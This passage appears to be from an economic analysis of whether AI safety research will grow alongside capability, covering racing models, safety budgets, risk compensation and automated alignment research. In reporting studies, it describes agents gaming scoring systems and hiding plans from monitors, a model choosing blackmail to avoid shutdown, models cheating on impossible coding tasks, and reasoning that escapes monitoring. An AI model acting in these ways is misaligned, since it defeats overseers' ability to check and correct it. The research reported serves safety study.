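For example, let α be 30 per cent a year, β 25 per cent and g one half. The firms race if the hazard is below 2.5 per cent a year, and they can't go on racing if it is above 15 per cent. In between, both firms would prefer to keep to the safe pace, but a firm convinced that its rival will race does best to race as well.

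So rising danger can lead firms to restrain themselves out of self-interest alone, which supports part of the optimists' case. In this example, though, the hazard might have to reach 15 per cent a year first, partly because the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted society's losses. The model assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed, so it can show that danger slows capability research but not that it leads to more safety research.

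Restraint also has to begin early enough. If capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leading firm may prefer to keep racing. Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain, because when a company develops a model internally long before releasing it, a rival can't see that it has exceeded the safe pace in time to respond. At moderate levels of hazard, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the time between development and release is short.

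In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and study two firms that can't restart development once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk of losing their profits in another month of development outweighs the profits that month would add. For instance, they would stop if another month raised profits by 2 per cent but carried a 3 per cent risk of disaster.

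In several of their examples, competing firms then go little further than a monopolist would. But both may race until disaster strikes if a firm learns of its rival's decision too slowly, or if neither trusts the other to be rational. Danger restrains the firms in this model when each is confident that the other will stop too. Inspections of AI companies could therefore reduce the hazard by building that confidence, even if they improved no safeguards.

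Foreign developers make that confidence harder to achieve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it soon has less to copy. During a longer pause, the growth of computing power would let it catch up faster. If the leader instead limits its own developers' monthly risk while the follower keeps racing, the leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the world becomes more likely to suffer one, because the leader's slower pace lets the follower catch up when AI is at its most dangerous.

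## How much safety a richer and more endangered society would buy

Developers consider only part of the danger they create, but voters and governments could consider the rest. Economists have good reason to expect them to care more about that danger as they get richer. An extra $10,000 a year matters much less to a rich family than to a poor one, while staying alive is worth more to people who have more to enjoy. A richer society should therefore give up a larger share of its income for safety, even if its values stay the same. This is the strongest theoretical case for expecting safety to grow by itself.

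### When new ideas become too dangerous

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper that came out in a journal in 2016, makes the case with what he calls a "Russian roulette" model. A new idea raises consumption by a proportion g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills everyone who would have enjoyed it. Research is worth doing if:

g > [π / (1 − π)] × (value of life / consumption)

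The last term is how many times their own consumption people would give up to stay alive for the period. Jones derives it from a standard description of how satisfaction depends on consumption, c:

value of life / consumption = ū · c^(γ − 1) + 1 / (1 − γ)

Here γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, and ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive. If γ is 2 and life is worth 4 times consumption, people would accept a risk of disaster of up to about 0.5 per cent for an idea that adds 2 per cent to consumption. If consumption doubles, life becomes worth 9 times consumption and they accept only about 0.2 per cent, and as consumption keeps growing they eventually stop doing research.

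The result depends on γ. If γ is below 1, the value of life grows only as fast as consumption, and people keep taking the same risks forever. Most estimates of γ are above 1.

Jones then adds a second kind of research, which saves lives, and researchers move into it as people get richer. There is some evidence that this has happened. Health's share of American research and development rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to more than 25 per cent in 2006, according to Jones. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) adds that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Clancy calls this evidence correlational, and other things also changed over those decades, including health insurance.

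Medicine is also an easy case, because the patient who takes a heart drug gets most of the benefit. Jones solves for the best allocation of researchers and sets aside whether a market would reach it. He notes that externalities could matter for existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or something equally permanent).

Income also grows slowly. It takes 35 years to double at 2 per cent a year, and seven years even at 10 per cent. If AI becomes much more dangerous within two or three years, any large increase in safety spending would have to come from people responding to the danger, since they won't be much richer by then.

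### Risk that rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask what would happen to the hazard over centuries. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, which can mean paying for protection or banning profitable but dangerous products. The hazard is:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology and x is actual consumption as a share of possible consumption. Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety would become safer.

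At first, while people are poor, the planner gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. If γ is above 1, it falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with technology that grows 2 per cent a year and a present hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks at nearly 0.2 per cent about 25 years from now. Their formulas imply that in the long run it falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, halving about every 170 years. The chance of long-term survival from today is about 65 per cent. They chose some of these values for clarity, so the shape of the curve matters more than the dates. But the example gives no reason to think that wealth could protect a society whose hazard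 doubles every few months.

In the model, faster growth also improves the chance of survival, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a hazard of 1 per cent a year, getting through it in five years instead of ten halves the risk it adds. In the illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The two terms in Gan's hazard equation come from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who distinguish state risk, the danger of using a technology, from transition risk, the danger of developing the next one. The argument for speed works best for state risk. If each development step carries a fixed transition risk, taking the steps faster doesn't change the total, though stopping permanently would lower it.

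For AI, the more important assumption is that safety progress speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Safety improves only with the passage of time, so the hazard at time t is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero. When a developer advances capabilities quickly but safety researchers still need years to understand each new kind of model, the situation is closer to this example than to balanced growth.

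Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge these limits. They say that growth makes people safer on balance unless policy fails badly and for a long time, and that their argument does not justify leaving risky technology unregulated. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. AI could still be advancing faster than that.

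Rich countries may also keep taking risks because they fear each other. The model leaves this out, since its planner has no rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one commenter argued that a country may build dangerous weapons to avoid being conquered, no matter how high its consumption is.

### What happened to pollution

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their result an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the claim that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich. Nancy Stokey explained this pattern in 1998 with a model much like theirs, in which richer people give up more consumption for a cleaner environment.

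The best-known evidence is a 1995 study by Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, which compared pollution across many countries. They found that several measures of urban air and river pollution, including sulphur dioxide, rose and then fell as countries grew richer. Most began to fall before income reached $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars. Later researchers found that the curve for air pollution changed shape a good deal when they added years or cities, so the turning points are not a reliable rule.

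Residents can see or smell many of these pollutants. They soon make people nearby ill, so a city that cleans its own air protects its own residents. Carbon dioxide is invisible, mixes into the whole atmosphere and does most of its harm later and elsewhere. There was also no cheap filter for it, so cutting emissions meant replacing the fuel. Britain and some other rich countries now emit much less than in 1990, but world emissions kept rising for decades after that.

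Where pollution did fall, regulation caused much of the decline. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker studied American factories, whose air pollution fell by about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew. In 2018 they estimated that stricter environmental regulation caused most of the fall, and that rising productivity and trade contributed much less. Wealth probably helped by making voters willing to pay for the rules, but firms did not clean up just because their customers had become richer.

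A loss of control over AI would be more like carbon dioxide than smog, because its harm would cross borders and one country's precautions would also protect everyone else. The pollution record therefore gives some hope that rich countries will regulate the AI harms their own voters can see, but much less hope that they will regulate loss of control, the harm that worries safety researchers most.

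### A budget for AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turns from wealth to danger. He assumes that society will build advanced AI and will face a single risk of extinction from it. People have income y, spend x of it on reducing the risk and consume the rest, c. They choose x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

The first term is the satisfaction they get from consumption now. δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises, and V is the value today of living on afterwards. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good as it would have done in consumption:

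u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) · c gives:

x / c = [−δ′(x) · x / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [V / (u′(c) · c)]

If s is the share of income spent on safety, x / c is the same as s / (1 − s). The first bracket is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, or how effective the spending is. The last is the value of remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. So:

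s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones puts cautious numbers into this formula. He assumes that 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its current level, so effectiveness is 0.01. He sets the risk at 1 per cent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person. The formula then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 per cent of GDP, or about $1,500 a year for each American. This estimate puts no value on future generations.

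In the baseline of his fuller calculation, Jones assumes that spending can eliminate at most half the risk, that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it, and that the danger arrives after ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year until the danger arrives.

| Risk without any spending | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
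| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

When the risk doubles from 0.5 to 1 per cent, optimal spending rises by 90 per cent, and when it doubles again, spending rises by another 47 per cent. The elasticities are about 0.9 and 0.55, both higher than Popp's 0.354 for energy patents. Yet even with optimal spending, the remaining risk rises each time, partly because Jones assumes that half the danger can't be removed at any price.

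Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the risk between 0 and 2 per cent, along with the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 12.8 per cent.

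Spending nothing on safety is best when even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of it, because people would do better to consume the money. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. It would buy less than a dollar's worth if the spending were a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

### How much the money would achieve

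The weakest part of the calculation is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones assumed and nobody has measured. His simulations treat very effective and nearly useless spending as equally likely, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance but makes the 8.1 per cent an average over guesses.

More effective safety research justifies more spending only up to a point, because once a small budget can remove most of the removable risk, further spending achieves little. If 0.1 per cent of a year's GDP were enough to halve the removable risk, with everything else in Jones's baseline unchanged, his equations would give a best budget of only about 0.12 per cent of GDP a year.

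That may be closer to the truth than the baseline. In Gan's calibration, 5 per cent of developers' compute, which would cost a tiny fraction of a year's GDP, is enough to halve the hazard in about eight months. But that figure is also illustrative, and together the two figures are consistent with a best budget anywhere from nothing to more than a tenth of the economy.

Researchers would also probably struggle to use the largest sums. The United States spends about 3.5 per cent of GDP on all research and development, so 15.8 per cent for AI safety alone would be more than four times as much. The energy inventors Popp studied ran short of good ideas in a far smaller boom. In Jones's model, each additional dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk, even if it pays for inexperienced staff or weaker projects.

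The large figures make more sense if "spending" includes forgone income. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly in lost business, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. A society could likewise reduce AI risk by delaying a profitable model, and the lost income would count as spending even if none of it went to researchers.

### Whose losses the budget counts

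Jones calls his calculation selfish because it ignores future generations, but it also assumes that everybody spends together. If only one of 340 million Americans spent $1,500 on AI safety, the risk would hardly change, so a selfish person would keep the money and hope that others paid.

A developer has more influence but still takes only a small part of the loss into account. If each life is valued at $10 million, Americans would together be willing to pay about $34 trillion to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The shareholders of a developer worth $1 trillion would expect to lose $10 billion from the same risk, or 0.03 per cent as much. Jones writes that AI companies' actions clearly have "huge externalities", and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

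Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about a planner who acts for everybody. With realistic attitudes to risk, such a planner would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely, and might refuse to build AI that can do every job better than people if the danger couldn't be eliminated. But they expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to build it, and suggest that these people are unusually willing to take risks. Several company heads have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent and continued developing AI.

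A greater threat of extinction can also leave people with less incentive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach this conclusion in *The Paradox of Doom*, arguing that people who may not survive have less reason to invest in the future. Parents who expect to die can still provide for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. In their model, a family of constant size discounts the future at exactly the yearly risk of extinction.

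That conclusion is too general, because a greater threat also makes each proportional reduction more valuable, and the two effects work in opposite directions. The table gives the value of halving a permanent hazard, in years of life at today's standard of living, for someone who also discounts the future at 2 per cent a year for reasons other than the hazard.

| Yearly hazard | Value if the hazard halves now | Value if it halves after ten years |
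|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 3% | 8.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 10% | 6.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 30% | 2.8 years | 0.1 years |

More danger makes prevention more attractive until the hazard reaches about 3 per cent a year, after which the effect reverses, most strongly for research that takes a long time. This paradox depends on the hazard being permanent. If the danger lasts only a few years, whoever survives can expect a long future, so more danger raises the value of prevention, as it does in Jones's model. The paradox is therefore mainly a reason to expect too little long-term research when people already believe they are doomed.

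### Safer systems that people push harder

All these budgets assume that safety gains last. But people who feel safer often take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In a classic 1975 study, Sam Peltzman examined American rules that required seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in new cars. He found that the rules had not reduced total road deaths. He also found some evidence that pedestrians made up a larger share of the deaths, as one would expect if better-protected drivers drove less carefully.

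Other researchers have disputed how large the effect is. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported that American seat-belt laws had saved lives, and found no significant evidence that drivers had become more reckless. So compensation may cancel all of a safety gain or almost none of it, depending on how much people gain by taking more risk.

A simple model shows when it could be severe for AI. Suppose a single developer, with no rivals, chooses a level of capability C to maximise:

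(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the second factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. C + k is what the developer has if all goes well, compared with nothing after a catastrophe, so k is what it would have without any new AI. The best choice is C = S − k, or no new AI if S is below k. With k equal to 1:

| Safety knowledge, S | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if capability had stayed at 1 |
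|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | not applicable |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Each improvement in safety leaves the world in more danger, because the developer uses it to build something more powerful. This is rational for the developer, whose own expected payoff rises every time. Someone with more to lose, such as a planner who counted everyone's lives, would choose differently. With k equal to 3 and S equal to 4, their best capability is 1 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 78 per cent.

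The example is extreme because it assumes that more capability is always worth having. If capability above 3 were useless, raising S from 4 to 8 would increase the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 47 to 69 per cent. Similarly, better aircraft led to more deaths at first, because hardly anyone would have flown in the earliest ones. Later improvements mostly made flying safer, because passengers gain little from a plane that flies more recklessly. Customers still seem to want much more capability from AI, which suggests that AI is closer to aviation's early stage.

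Nobody has measured risk compensation among AI developers. If they offset 30 per cent of every safety gain by taking more risk, about as much as in Gan's racing model, the effectiveness in Jones's first calculation would fall from 0.01 to 0.007 and the budget from 1.8 to about 1.3 per cent of GDP. If they offset every gain completely, safety research alone would provide no protection, and a government would have to limit developers' capability advances before funding more safety research.

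## Whether more capable AI makes safety research cheaper

Prices, danger, regulation and wealth all increase safety research by raising demand for it. AI could also make the research cheaper. Suppose a developer has a fixed safety research budget of $10 million a year. If better AI models cut the cost of a typical project from $100,000 to $20,000, the developer can fund 500 projects a year instead of 100. Some safety properties might even improve without any research, since more capable models should misunderstand instructions less often.

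### What solar power borrowed from computer chips

Solar power became cheaper partly in this way. Most solar cells are made of purified silicon, as computer chips are. For decades chipmakers paid for better ways to purify it, and solar manufacturers used the results, along with silicon that the chipmakers had rejected. *Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet, 2006) attributes 43 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2001 to bigger factories, 30 per cent to more efficient modules and 12 per cent to cheaper silicon. The chipmakers' progress helped, but most of the fall came from work on solar power itself.

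The borrowing also reached a limit in the 2000s, when solar manufacturers began to need more silicon than chipmakers could spare. The price of silicon rose more than tenfold by 2008, then fell once companies had built factories to supply the solar industry.

AI safety can get much more from AI progress than the solar industry got from chipmaking, which supplied a raw material, because AI models can do some of the safety research. But better models also increase the danger that this research has to offset, whereas better chips never made the solar industry's job harder.

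### AI agents that do alignment research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem in alignment. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. To imitate this, researchers have a weak model teach a stronger one and measure how much of its ability the stronger model shows despite the poor teaching. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

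Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, scored 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another method the researchers tried worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

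The agents also cheated. On the programming problems, they skipped the weak teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked. They extracted some correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical task of reducing ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers, and a method failed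 if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the full team of agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours for each idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.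 Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day.

### What people still did

In both experiments, people had already done much of the hard thinking by deciding which faults mattered, finding tests for them and checking that the tests were sound. With a score to aim at, the agents needed little further guidance. Chen and colleagues found that giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. In the earlier experiment, however, the agents did much better when each began with a different research direction.

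Agents are less useful for deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how agents and people create new benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. METR likewise found that none of the tests its AI models designed were useful.

Agents also struggle to check each other's work. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents were not good enough at locating where another agent had exploited a flaw in its scoring. Chen and colleagues' monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating the monitors confirmed produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to score highly might tamper with the scoring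 and hide it better.

Companies have begun to automate safety work outside such experiments. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks automatically at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, nearly three months early. The goal covered only the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Finding jailbreaks for these filters suits automation well because each attempt either gets past the filter or doesn't.

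### The forecast that capability research will speed up first

Much capability research is just as easy to check. In January 2026, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecast that AI would make most areas of capability research ten times as fast before it did the same for safety research. The essay scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect how much AI can speed them up. The weighted average was 6.45 for capability research and 5.21 for safety research. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on new insights and progress is hard to judge. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scored highest, at 7.35.

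Which kind of research speeds up first matters a great deal if the delay between them is long. In the essay's example, capability research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, and safety research follows in 2032. In those two years, capability research would make as much progress as it would have made in 20 years at the old pace, while safety research might make little more than two years' worth.

The author spent about a week on the forecast and was unsure of both the scores and the weights, which heavily affect the result. If safety research scored as well as capability research for the quality of its feedback, the gap between the averages would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.06, so the forecast rests mainly on the claim that capability research gets better feedback. Doubling the weight on shortages of computing power, which hold back capability research more, would cut the gap to 0.14. The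 forecast also leaves out the possibility that a much better model would speed up every area at about the same time.

One reader objected that capability research will also become harder to check. When models can do most week-long tasks, researchers may have to wait a week to measure each improvement. Safety researchers already use quicker substitutes because they can't run their most natural test, which would be to give an AI system enough power to take over and see whether it does. This is a good reason to expect the gap in speed between safety and capability research to narrow, but the substitutes help only if they measure the right thing.

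### Why safety results are hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive them. The paper distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" ones on which experts may disagree. Capability research has fuzzy tasks too, but developers can usually test whether a new model does better. They can't test as directly whether a model would misuse real power, because they have to draw conclusions from experiments in which it has none.

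Human reviewers can reward only what they notice, so training agents on their approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. They would also have far more to read, so they might rush.

Even correct studies can together support a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers all find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10 per cent. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

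Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in science, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer that wrongly trusts a dangerous model may not get a chance to correct the error.

### One slow step

Judging what the results mean may therefore remain slow even when agents do everything else. If s is the share of a project's time that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest k times as fast, then:

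overall speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s) / k]

Suppose a safety project takes 100 days, including 20 days in which people decide what to test and how to interpret the results. If AI makes the other 80 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If the other work took no time, the project would still take 20 days.

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times as fast | Limit |
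|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Speeding up safety research 3.6 times would be a large gain by itself. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research offsets a 2.8-fold rise in the raw danger, so safety can keep pace with danger that doubles every eight months. With the speed-up, it could keep pace with danger that doubled every 2.3 months. But safety could still fall behind if AI sped up capability research more. If the two had been keeping pace, and AI then made the danger grow ten times as fast and safety knowledge only 3.6 times as fast, the hazard would rise by about 74 per cent a month. If capability research had an equally slow step, such as waiting for large training runs, both would run 3.6 times as fast and the hazard would stay level.

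Experiments can slow safety research even when no people are involved. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try hundreds of ideas because each took 30 minutes to train. Run one after another, 150 attempts of that length need 75 hours of training. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and 150 attempts that took five days each would need 750 days. A developer could run many at once on more computers, but the agents then couldn't use what they learned from one attempt to design the next. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

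A developer could also hire more people to do the judging, though safety has few specialists, or use AI to help. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggests that AI-assisted supervision might improve as AI does, whereas supervision by people alone becomes less reliable and more expensive as tasks get harder. In debate, one such approach, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the argument. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that present versions of debate can handle safety assessments, because these versions have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason. If someone solved this problem, the slow step would take less time and the whole table would look much better for safety.

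### Safety scores that rise with capability

The other hope is that safety improves by itself as models become more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Results on tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge followed it closely, with correlations of around 0.8, where 1 would mean that the test and the capability score ranked the models in the same order. Sycophancy did not improve with capability, and more capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

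*Safetywashing* got its title because a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. A high correlation between a safety property and capability is still good news about that property, since buyers who want capability will get the property too. But it also means that extra research money would do more good elsewhere.

A model can recognize that an action is wrong and still take it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model reads emails revealing that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. One model noted that using the affair against him could count as blackmail, then decided to do it anyway because the stakes were high. Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in such tests more often than Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation. Later Claude models did much better, after Anthropic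 changed its safety training.

The growth in ability that makes agents better researchers has also made some safety work harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a monitor check it for bad intentions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Gan's calibration assumes that safety knowledge never loses value, but monitoring written reasoning is becoming less useful while developers still rely on it.

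Models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. Bowkis and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that such behaviour gets worse on harder tasks.

Greater capability seems to make models safer by helping them know more and make fewer mistakes. It does much less for safety that depends on what a model tries to do, or on whether people can find that out.

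### Training that carries over to new situations

A model's behaviour depends on its training, and no developer can train it on every situation it will meet. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of teaching Claude to behave well in situations like the blackmail test. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system resisted a similar temptation, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also explained why the AI resisted, and to about 1 per cent with more such examples.

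The researchers achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth as much text by training on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. This model also did better in a broader audit. Training on cases like the test had improved the test score without reducing bad behaviour in audits the researchers had kept separate, so it made the test less useful as a warning and left most of the problem in place.

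Documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, also helped when combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems. Together they cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would survive training that rewarded cheating.

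In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give another reason to think that explanations matter. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about the values a model should have. Two models given identical alignment training afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Developers can use this to make alignment training generalize better. It also means that a method that works on one model may have a different effect on a model with a different training history.

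These are some of the best results from a company that tried many methods. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Researchers have shown that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, but they can't yet reliably predict when it will.

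### From experiments to real protection

Premise 4 requires methods that work on the models people use. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, and found an improvement of half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, so the result is weak evidence that the method can't work.

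Chen and colleagues had more success. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could only create training examples. After about 60 hours, its best set of around 2,400 examples brought the model's score in an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its examples, and the score covers only the ten faults it was trying to fix.

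Developers also have to adopt what researchers find, and at least one does. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used their methods in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

Solid evidence now shows that money and computing power can reduce known faults quickly and at low cost when good tests for them exist. Premise 4 also requires that the improvement last in much more capable models and in untested situations, and that somebody notice when it doesn't. Nobody has shown this for the rare or hidden failures that could end human control. Agents have no score to improve when a failure has no test, and a model that behaves well only while people are watching would pass existing tests.

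Researchers could start to measure whether agents can be trusted with the slow step. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research questions that scientists settled too recently for the agents to have learned the answers. They also propose using problems that an expert can judge but an ordinary reviewer can't, then checking whether AI help brings the reviewer closer to the expert's verdict. Poor results would be a clear reason not to rely on that help, though good results would not prove that it works on questions no expert can answer.

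## What developers, funders and governments have done so far

Cheaper safety research helps only if somebody pays for more of it. Safety research has grown a great deal as AI has become more capable, as optimists expected. Capability research has also grown quickly, so safety research could double and still shrink as a share of all AI research. Hardly anyone publishes figures for both using the same definition.

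### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in a large database of academic papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output rose 312 per cent over that period, or about 33 per cent a year, but safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

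An earlier count, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave a share of 2 per cent, for 2017 to 2022. The share probably rose, even though the two counts match. Safety articles increased 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole "more than doubled", according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. If AI research grew 2.2-fold, safety's share nearly doubled. A share that rose from 1.3 to 2.4 per cent would still average about 2 per cent over the six years.

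These counts use a very broad definition of AI safety, which ETO had to write itself because researchers have no accepted standard for what belongs in the field. It covers research clusters on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, so a paper on biased recruitment software counts as much as one on an AI agent that deceives its owner.

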